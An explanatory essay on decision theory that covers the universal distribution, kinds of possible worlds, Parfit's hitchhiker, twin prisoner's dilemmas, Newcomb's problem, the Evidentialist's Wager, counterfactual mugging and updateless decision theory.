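# Cooperation across possible worlds: the universal distribution, precommitment and acausal influence among copies

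## What are the universal distribution, possible worlds and precommitment?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Some decision theorists hold that an agent can have good reason to accept a loss in the world it observes because its copies, meaning agents elsewhere that run the same decision procedure, gain from the policy of accepting such losses. Suppose a policy costs you $100 here and brings a copy of you $10,000 in another world that counts for as much as this one. You will only ever observe the loss, but the policy gains $9,900 across the two worlds. Because you and the copy reason alike, you can't adopt the policy in one world and reject it in the other, so, according to this argument, you should pay.

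In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues along these lines from two premises. The first is what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality: in a game where each player does better by exploiting the other, a player who faces a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because that makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. The second is that the universe is probably large enough to contain such opponents far away. The link between the two choices is called acausal influence because it depends on similarity or prediction, without either agent causally affecting the other. Decision theories disagree about whether it should count. Causal decision theory ignores it and ranks acts by their expected effects. Evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues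 (2025) put it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

The argument also needs a rule for how much each world counts, an account of what the other worlds are, and a reason to stick to the policy after learning that one is in a world where it leaves one worse off.

### Program length and the universal distribution

A computer program is a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits in it. A thing's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most of the literature calls this "Kolmogorov complexity", after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a string of one million ones, which a few words describe completely, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

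The universal distribution turns these lengths into weights. Take a universal computer U, one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The weight of an output x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p for which U(p) = x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, give the formula an intuitive reading: m(x) is the chance that U outputs x when somebody picks its input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Ten tosses spell out a particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024. Thirteen tosses spell out a particular 13-bit program one time in 8,192. The 10-bit program therefore outweighs the 13-bit one by 8 to 1, and every further bit halves the weight again.

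An output produced by several programs gets the sum of their weights, so one 10-bit program and two 13-bit programs give it a weight of 10/8,192. Leonid Levin proved that this sum is never more than a constant multiple of the shortest program's term, so people often skip the sum and describe the weight as 2 to the minus description length.

One technical condition is that no program may be the beginning of a longer program. This ensures that the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Without this condition, the two one-bit strings would have a total weight of 1, the four two-bit strings would add another 1, and so on without end.

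If coin tosses produced a string of one hundred ones directly, its probability would be 2^(−100), about 1 in 10^30, the same as for any other string of that length. But if a 20-bit program (an illustrative figure) prints the string, its weight under the universal distribution is at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. A patternless string of the same length has no such short program to raise its weight.

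Ray Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed setting the prior probability of a sequence, the probability it has before any evidence comes in, by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the mathematics around 1970. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the result as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest, since the universal distribution gives every program some weight but gives simpler programs more. "Universal" means that, for any computable distribution, the universal distribution gives every output at least some fixed fraction of the weight that distribution gives it. So, as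 Vitányi explains in *A General System for Machine Learning*, it can replace any computable prior and yield almost the same predictions.

All of this assumed one particular computer U, and different computers assign different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the damage: changing the reference machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, and the same constant works for every output. Levin, in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), the English translation of a dissertation from 1971, credits the underlying result about description lengths to Kolmogorov and, independently, to Solomonoff. The proof idea is short. In the notation of *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013), V(up) = U(p), where u is a fixed program that makes machine V imitate machine U. If u is 50 bits long,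 then anything with an n-bit program on U has a program of n + 50 bits on V, and no weight falls by more than a factor of 2^50. The same works in the other direction with a different translator. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, write the theorem as a double inequality,

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x) for every x,

where M_U and M_V are the weights on the two machines (in a version of the distribution suited to growing sequences) and c and C are positive constants. They point out how strong this is by comparing a fair coin with a slightly unfair one. If the unfair coin lands heads 51% of the time, then it gives a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times the probability that the fair coin does, and the ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. Two universal distributions can never drift apart like that.

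Still, a constant factor of 2^50 is about a quadrillion, and much smaller factors are enough to matter. In the 8-to-1 example, if the 10-bit program needs 14 bits on another machine while the 13-bit program stays the same length, the second program outweighs the first by 2 to 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the choice between two fixed machines stops mattering, in a sense, as sequences get longer, but if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the ratio between the weights they give it can be anything at all. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives the example of a convoluted machine on which the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room make a very short program.

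The usual reply, which Neth (2022) describes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that the choice of machine is subjective but eventually stops mattering, because predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This reassures a forecaster with a long record of observations more than someone who wants to compare whole worlds by their starting weights, before any observations. The argument for accepting losses on behalf of copies requires that comparison.

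No one can compute the distribution exactly. One can approximate m(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p halts with output x. Suppose the total is 1/8,192 and a certain 10-bit program is still running. The total will rise to 9/8,192 if that program halts with output x, but the program will add nothing if it runs forever. No general method can determine whether it will halt, because that would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Predictions are even harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and Sterkenburg notes that a later approximation of the ratio is not guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. Practical uses of the universal distribution therefore rely on guesses about which things have short programs.

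To extend the universal distribution from strings to worlds, one treats a world as something a program could produce, with its laws and starting conditions written into the program. This assigns weights to worlds but doesn't assume that the universe is running on a computer. McQueen and Müller say explicitly that the machines are only mathematical ingredients in the definition of a probability. A more ambitious proposal, UDASSA (for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), weights individual moments of observers' experience by how simply a program can pick them out.

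### Four kinds of other world

The phrase "other worlds" covers at least four different things in this literature, and the case for believing in them varies a great deal.

Quantum branches come from Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a physicist measures a particle that is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, both results occur on this interpretation. One branch contains a physicist who saw 0, the other contains a physicist who saw 1, and the result looks random to each of them. Max Tegmark has sorted proposals for parallel universes into four levels, and quantum branches are Level III. According to his paper *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), they rest on the assumption that the basic equation of quantum mechanics always holds, even during measurements. Experiments so far support that equation, but they don't rule out rival theories in which a superposition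 collapses to a single result and the other branch doesn't exist. If the branches do exist, physics already gives them natural weights (one half each in this example), so there is no need to count bits.

Distant regions of space could contain copies of you without any unusual reading of quantum mechanics. If space is infinite and matter fills it in a suitably varied way, then every arrangement that can occur in a finite volume occurs somewhere, including the one you are in. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, places an identical copy of you about 10^(10^29) metres away. These regions have the same laws as ours but different starting conditions. Tegmark calls them Level I and considers them rather uncontroversial, since the copy follows from standard cosmology if space is infinite. However, the evidence Tegmark lists for infinite space is that it looks flat and smooth on large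 scales, and a flat space can be finite.

Cosmologists consider a Level II multiverse, further out, made up of separate bubbles of space in which the constants of nature may differ. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes the cosmological multiverse as a hypothesis that has not been verified experimentally, although most of its ingredients rest on well-tested physics. The paper distinguishes this multiverse from the many worlds of quantum mechanics.

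A simulation is a world that runs on a computer inside another world, and base reality is a world that nobody is simulating. Whether simulated copies of a person exist depends much more on what civilisations choose to build than on new fundamental physics. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that we should be highly confident that either we are simulated or simulated beings of certain types don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. One can accept this claim without believing that any simulation exists.

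The final collection consists of all computable structures, meaning every world that some program could produce. It is closely related to Tegmark's Level IV, which contains all mathematical structures, each with its own fundamental equations, on the assumption that to exist mathematically is to exist physically. Level IV is larger, since many mathematical structures are not computable. The universal distribution covers only the computable ones, so it gives no weight to a world containing a device that solves the halting problem. Matolcsi asks why anyone should be so certain that ours isn't such a world.

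Whether quantum branches and distant regions exist is a question of physics, and evidence can count for or against them. Whether simulations exist depends on what someone has built. The full set of computable structures is only a space of hypotheses to assign weights to, unless one also accepts something like Tegmark's assumption. These differences affect what "gain" means in the argument. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, a copy in another branch exists and gets the $10,000. If the other world is only one that might have been actual, nobody gets the money, and the case for paying has to be that the policy looked good before one knew which world was actual. Authors therefore differ on whether a world's weight is the probability that it is the actual one, a degree of reality, or how much one cares about what happens in it.

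### Expected utility and precommitment

An option's expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all possible outcomes. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. By this standard, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain, because it saves ten lives in expectation. Carlsmith says effective altruists generally accept this trade.

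The argument about copies uses the same calculation but replaces the probabilities with the weights of worlds. If this world has a 10-bit program and the copy's world has a 13-bit one, and nothing else differs, losing $100 here is worthwhile only if the copy gains more than $800.

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an action that one may later have reason not to take. The usual illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and only one other driver comes past. In a version with dollar amounts, being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to him, and the driver will take him home for $1,000. He has no cash and can pay only after they arrive. She is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise, and she drives on if she thinks he won't pay.

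Once he is home, paying costs him $1,000 and gets him nothing, because the ride is over. But if he would refuse to pay for that reason, the driver can probably tell, and she won't take him home. Suppose she judges correctly 99% of the time. A man who will pay gets the ride with probability 0.99 and ends up $999,000 better off when he does, so his expected gain is $989,010. A man who won't pay gets the ride only when she misjudges him, so his expected gain is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. With these amounts, a man who will pay has the higher expected gain if she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

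So in the desert he would like to bind himself to paying. With a phone, he might sign a contract that forfeits $5,000 to a third party if he doesn't pay the driver, which would make paying the cheaper option once he got home. Without a phone, he can only resolve to pay. His resolve has to be firm enough that the driver sees it in his face and that he still acts on it at home, when he has nothing left to gain by paying.

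The man who hands over the $1,000 has already been rescued in that same world, so he can see how the commitment helped him. In the argument about copies, the payment and the rescue happen in different worlds, so the person who pays may never have been rescued.

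## In what sense can my choice influence what my copies do?

The driver in the desert can see the hitchhiker's face, so the hitchhiker's willingness to pay has an ordinary causal effect on whether he gets home. A copy of you in another quantum branch or a distant region of space can't see you, so any influence you have over what it does must be acausal. Decision theorists study this kind of influence with a prisoner's dilemma between copies.

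### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the game these payoffs (the numbers are what you receive):

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

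Each player cares only about their own payoff. Each knows that the other is an exact deterministic copy, so the same inputs will lead both to the same choice.

Your act has no effect in the other room, so under causal decision theory (CDT) you assign the same probability q to the other player cooperating whichever act you are considering. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so a player who follows CDT defects. The copy reasons the same way, so both players get 1.

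Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you judge each act by how good the news would be if you learned that you had done it. You cooperate because you would expect 2 if you learned that you had cooperated, knowing that your copy had too, and 1 if you learned that you had defected.

Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. An agent following FDT treats both players' acts as outputs of one decision procedure and chooses the output with the best result. You get 2 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" in both rooms and 1 if it outputs "defect" in both. Soares and Fallenstein present this reasoning under the name updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and illustrate the contrast with two diagrams. In the causal diagram, the two acts are separate nodes, and changing one doesn't affect the other. In the logical diagram, a single node for the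 shared algorithm feeds into both acts. On either account, the players cooperate purely out of self-interest.

### How similar must the other player be?

Exact copies are a special case. Suppose instead that the other player matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make. For a follower of EDT, cooperating is worth 2p, because you get 2 if the other player matches you and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds 3/4. At 80%, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and at 70% the two values are reversed.

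The threshold depends on the payoffs, and the general rule comes from a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and you get $1,000 more either way. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000.

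Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. Suppose each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. The other prisoner's choice then plays the role of the prediction. Newcomb's problem doesn't require an actual prediction, only that your million depends on a process that tends to match your choice and that you can't affect. The best such process would be a replica of you in a replica of your situation, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica.

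EDT and CDT can disagree even when the replica is very rough. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, they disagree whenever the process is right more than (1 + r)/2 of the time on average, which is 50.05% here. The same formula gives the 3/4 threshold in the earlier game, where defecting gains you 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to you, so r is 1/2. If each player could give up $100 to bring the other $10,000, a match rate of just over 50.5% would be enough. EDT therefore recommends cooperating even when the players are only slightly alike, provided each gives up little and benefits the other a lot.

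Hofstadter's argument for superrationality leads to a similar conclusion for people who aren't copies. If a symmetric problem has one rational answer, all fully rational players will find it, so each should pick the option that is best when everyone picks it. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, thinks this argument is strong for identical agents who know they are identical, know that the others know it, and so on. The argument fails when agents differ or don't know whether they do. Lewis points out that players could also be alike because they share the same kinds of irrationality.

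### Evidence, shared computation and common cause

There are three ways to describe the link between you and a copy. Your choice may be evidence about the copy's choice. Both choices may be results of the same computation, as when two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8. Or an earlier event, such as the copying, may have given both of you the same dispositions, which then cause each choice separately. For an exact copy, all three descriptions are true. Causal decision theorists can accept the common cause, but they deny that it gives you a reason to cooperate, since you can't control a past event.

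The descriptions lead to different recommendations in a hypothetical case known as the smoking lesion, where smoking is harmless but a certain lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking is evidence that you have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, and so does FDT, as long as the lesion isn't running anything like your decision procedure.

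Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, then noticing the desire is already evidence that you have the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. This works only if you can observe whatever is influencing your choice. But if you could observe everything that shapes your decision, your final act might add no evidence about your copy either, and EDT might then agree with CDT in the cases where people use it to get a different answer.

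FDT avoids relying on mere correlation, but it needs an account of when two physical systems run the same procedure. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm when it is disguised or written in another programming language. An opponent who copies you 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise is fairly easy to model as your algorithm plus some randomness. It is much less clear how to treat someone whose algorithm merely correlates with yours, or who predicts you from a crude model.

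Deterministic procedures also pose a logical problem. Such a procedure has only one possible output, so asking what would happen if it gave another means reasoning from an impossibility, and in standard logic everything follows from that. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always chooses Low, when High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. A method that searches for proofs about the best action can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium. It can therefore also prove "if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3", and if it tries Medium before High, it will report that Medium is best. The method avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice in a suitable setting, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general theory of such conditionals that is good enough for decision-making.

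FDT gives a clear treatment of exact copies, but its treatment of near-copies depends on a notion of similarity that nobody has defined precisely. EDT can handle near-copies with ordinary conditional probabilities, but its defenders then have to explain away the smoking lesion problem.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Carlsmith's main case against CDT is a twin prisoner's dilemma. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you, move the copy far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard. Each of you can take $1,000 or send $1,000,000 to the other. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, even if the rooms are light-years apart. You couldn't make the boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars. Since you will both make the same choice, you can only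 end up with $1,000 or $1,000,000, so Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to defect by taking the $1,000.

Leslie (1991) had described a similar case, in which you have an exact double in the other half of the universe. If you want a bird there killed, you need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" because it isn't real causation but guarantees the result just as well.

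Carlsmith argues that determinism is no more of an objection to choosing what your copy writes than to making ordinary choices in a deterministic world. The past fixes what a deterministic system will write, but it also fixes what you will decide to have for breakfast. If you can still decide what to have for breakfast, then you can decide what the copy writes in the same sense. Your decision settles what the copy was going to write all along, without changing it from one thing to another. Anyone who thinks that free choice is incompatible with determinism will reject this argument, but will then have trouble saying what any decision theory is for in a deterministic world.

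The whiteboard example is persuasive partly because the twins are such exact copies. If one twin has a blue hat and the other a red one, their doodles may soon differ. Carlsmith accepts that this weakens the intuition, but argues that the twins' choices about whether to send the money could still be strongly correlated, and that this is the correlation that matters.

Nate Soares has replied that the influence seems magical because people take "you" to mean one particular body. On Soares's view, the decision procedure exists in many places and governs each person who runs it, but those people don't control one another. Suppose two people are playing a game in which each does best by hunting a stag if the other does too. Both recognise the game, do the same short calculation, and hunt the stag. If asked to draw a picture, they would draw different things, because drawing involves far more of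 a person's memories and habits than the calculation did.

Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and thought much of the remaining disagreement was about words. Both he and Soares would cooperate with the twin. But Soares's distinction affects how many copies you should expect to have. A duplicate of your whole mind may be unimaginably far away, whereas a simple rule for deciding whether to cooperate could exist in a great many otherwise different minds. This benefit is limited to choices that the rule actually settles. As Soares notes, someone still torn about Newcomb's problem draws on much more of their own personality to decide, so fewer others share their decision procedure.

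### The case for causal decision theory

Lewis would defect however alike the two players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. The other player will either betray you or not, whatever you do, and in both cases you are better off defecting. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up much poorer if they are rational. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was either already in the box or not. The predictor offers better options to people who will choose badly, and two-boxers make the most of the worse options they get. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes whether or not the million was there.

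This is a serious argument, and many philosophers accept it. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one, while most of the rest were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. The argument looks weakest against an exact copy, because the case in which the copy cooperates and I defect can't happen. A causal decision theorist can answer that in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature rule out every act except the one I will perform, so any decision theory has to include impossible alternatives. But determinism also creates other problems for causal decision theory.

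Arif Ahmed's best-known example appears in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes in determinism and must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine that she will now take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suzie can't affect the distant past, so under CDT she holds her probability for P fixed, and Bet 1 is then better by exactly $9 whatever that probability is. Yet she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true.

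*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* questions how much this intuition proves. If P is just the claim that the past causes Suzie to choose as she does, it isn't obvious that P lies outside her causal control. The careful version of the example is less open to this objection because it concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) turns the worry into a proof. You firmly believe D, a deterministic theory of physics, and face two problems. In the first, you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right, so you should obviously raise it. In the second, you receive, say, $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 for keeping your hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You can't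 affect H, so a causal decision theorist should keep the hand down, as in Newcomb's problem.

Elga shows that no theory can give both answers if it evaluates an act by averaging over outcomes on the supposition that you perform it, as EDT and the standard versions of CDT do. Suppose that, to get the first problem right, a theory assigns D a probability of 0.9 both on the supposition that you raise your hand and on the supposition that you don't. If you raise your hand and D is true, H is true too, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. If you keep your hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. That difference is worth at least $800,000, far more than the $1,000, so the theory ranks raising your hand higher in the second problem too. Other numbers change the size of the gap, but there is always a gap, and with a big enough prize it outweighs the $1,000.

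Causal decision theorists have several replies. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the usual treatment of "if I had done otherwise" and propose replacing it while keeping causal decision theory (CDT). On the usual treatment, doing otherwise in a deterministic world would have required breaking the laws of nature. This biases CDT against endorsing any deterministic theory, including Newtonian physics.

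Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but denies that an agent must act on the same probabilities in both problems. Suppose Death has written down the city where he will meet you, and you think it is 60% likely to be Damascus and 40% likely to be Aleppo. If surviving is worth 10, CDT values going to Aleppo at 6 and Damascus at 4. But as you set off for Aleppo, you become more confident that Death wrote "Aleppo", and the trip starts to look worse. So your beliefs about the past depend on what you expect to do, which depends on the prizes. Since the prizes differ between Elga's problems, an agent who starts with the same beliefs in each can end up with different ones. If someone faces both problems at once, Fusco adds the payoffs and treats the result as a new problem, which usually won't have Newcomb's structure.

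This answers the proof well, but it doesn't help Suzie. Bet 1 beats Bet 2 by $9 at every probability, so shifts in her beliefs before she acts make no difference. A causal decision theorist has to accept her certain loss, deny that she faces a genuine decision, or change how the theory handles the past and the laws.

### Selfish copies and copies with shared goals

Even if choices are linked in the way that EDT or FDT requires, what you should do depends on whether you care about your copies. In Armstrong's example, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads, and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Without knowing the result, each person must decide how much they would pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If there are two people, they will give the same answer because they are identical.

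Suppose they all pay £x and care about the total welfare of everyone created. Heads means one loss of x, and tails means two gains of 1 − x. The expected total is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, or 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy at any price below 67p. Now suppose they care about average welfare instead. Tails counts as a single gain of 1 − x, so the expected value is ½ − x and they should pay no more than 50p. At a price of 60p, those who care about total welfare expect to gain 10p and those who care about average welfare expect to lose 10p, although the coin, the coupon and the link between their choices are the same.

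Selfish copies may fall into either group, depending on what selfishness means. Someone who cares about whichever single copy exists after heads should pay at most 50p, while someone who cares only about this particular body, and not about a heads world that contains a different one, should pay up to 67p.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory gets these answers without first settling what probability a newly created person should give to the coin having landed tails. It also extends to agents who are not identical, through what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, which is a restriction on the agents' joint choices that turns out to be true if they all believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will both choose alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it will both cooperate, whereas two players who believe "we will choose differently" will both defect, and so choose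 alike. An agent following the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. Armstrong doesn't claim that the theory is ideal, and it still needs a rule for dividing the gains when the agents want different things.

One attempt to rescue CDT also depends on shared goals. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating you, you might be the simulation, in which case taking one box could cause the real you to get the million. But a selfish simulation doesn't care about the real person's money. Carlsmith adds that the rescue fails for selfish twins in the prisoner's dilemma, who may know which twin they are.

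In the twin prisoner's dilemma, selfish players can cooperate because each one's payoff depends on the other's choice. Accepting a $100 loss so that a copy gains $10,000 is different, because the whole gain goes to the copy. The link between their choices gives a purely selfish agent no reason to pay once the agent knows that they are the one who loses. An altruist does have a reason to pay, and may have one even if they doubt that acausal influence should count.

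### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder et al., 2021) begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a life-saving cure. Box A has one dose. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in Box B if she expected you to take only that box, and none if she expected you to take both.

According to EDT, taking one box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation. Taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. According to CDT, two-boxing is better by exactly one life. Suppose you are 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT. If you weight each theory's stakes by your confidence in it, one-boxing scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, which favors two-boxing.

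But other people may face the same choice. If EDT is right, your choice is also evidence about what similar people do, so an altruist counts the lives they save too, whereas if CDT is right, your choice does not affect theirs and the stakes stay at one life. EDT's stakes need to grow by a factor of 11.25 for one-boxing to win, and twelve perfectly correlated people, including you, are enough. Even if your one-boxing raises the probability that each of the others one-boxes by only one percentage point, 1,025 others are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could support 10^16 future lives, and they expect some of those people to approach such problems much as you do. The same argument works with FDT in place of EDT.

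Comparing the stakes requires a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that EDT and CDT have an obvious one, because the two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how valuable a life is. They also consider that some people may tend to do the opposite of what you do. If these people outnumbered the ones who resemble you, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, but MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to expect this unless you have grounds for thinking you are unusual.

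An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of you, and both choices would be linked to infinitely many saved lives. To rank the choices, MacAskill and colleagues compare expected value within ever larger regions centred on you. This ranking can depend on where people are located, and it conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is at least as good as another if it has the same people and none of them is worse off. They expect that most views that avoid these problems will leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

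The main objection is to hedging itself. Perhaps you should follow the correct decision theory, or the one you find most credible, even when an unlikely rival implies that more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people seem to hedge in simpler cases. Most would give up a stick of gum, the only thing at stake according to CDT, if EDT implied that doing so would save a million lives. But the same method lets tiny credences decide the choice. If ten billion people faced the cure problem, each with the one-point correlation above, a credence in EDT of little more than one in a billion would be enough to favor one-boxing.

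Hedging between decision theories also leads to a regress. A rule for hedging is itself a theory about how to decide, so you could be uncertain about that rule too and need another rule to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They therefore conclude only that if you ought to hedge between decision theories, then as an altruist you should generally act as EDT recommends, even if you think CDT is much more likely to be correct.

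## Why would anyone accept a loss in this world for a gain in another?

Someone who pays $100 so that a copy in another world gains $10,000 gets nothing back, and may even know that the other world never came about. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of such a payment.

### The counterfactual mugging

A predictor called Omega, which you know to be honest and reliable, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

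Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, you have learned only that the coin landed tails, and your values haven't changed. But paying is now worth −$100, while refusing is still worth nothing.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay. CDT recommends this because paying would lose you $100 and can't cause Omega to give you $10,000. EDT treats your choice as evidence, as it does with a twin, but you already know how the coin landed, so learning that you had paid would only tell you that you were $100 poorer.

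Nesov adds that the coin lands the same way in almost all quantum branches, so practically no copy of you collects the $10,000. Gary Drescher had earlier discussed a similar case in *Good and Real*, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you find the large box empty, and argued that you should still leave the $1,000 behind. Drescher thinks such sacrifices are easier to justify if the coin toss is a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation is right, because the original 50–50 probabilities then describe real branches. In Nesov's version, you have to care how a policy does across possibilities, including one you know didn't happen.

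A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega arrives and says, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated what you would do after tails, and you refused." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Both visits were equally likely, and you are that sort of person only if you pay when the coin lands tails.

### Dai's updateless proposal

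Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes a procedure that pays. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

The agent can be treated as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y, its decision. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output. Any program that uses S as a subroutine, giving it an input and working with the output, will receive Y whenever it supplies X. The same is true of a program that uses a different subroutine whose outputs always match those of S.

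We can treat the physical universe as a program with the agent inside it. If the universe contains several copies of the agent in the same situation, the program calls S once for each copy, with the same input, and gets the same answer each time. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it keeps a list of all the world-programs it cares about and a utility function that scores how they run. In the simplest case, what happens in one world doesn't affect how much the agent values what happens in another. The total score is then the sum of each world's value multiplied by its weight.

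For each possible output, the agent estimates how every world on the list would run if S returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest total. It can't always calculate the consequences exactly, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that assigns them probabilities, and calls building one an open problem.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees tails sets the probability of heads to zero and rescales the rest. Dai's agent has no separate step for updating. It includes in its sum every world where its output makes a difference, even when its observations show that it is in a different one. It can ignore only the other worlds, since they add the same amount to every option's total.

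The agent still learns from evidence, because its input includes everything it has observed and it can respond differently to different inputs. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and gets a score based on the probabilities it gave. The best policy is to assign red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would get the same numbers by updating.

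### The mugging as a short program

Dai writes the mugging as a program of a few lines, with the coin reversed so that Omega asks for money after heads. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on the input "heads". The program adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". If Omega predicts perfectly, the results are:

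| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same as before the toss, even though the agent calculates this after seeing heads. With these amounts, paying is better whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. Under EDT, this is also the match rate above which it is better to give up $100 to bring a near-copy $10,000.

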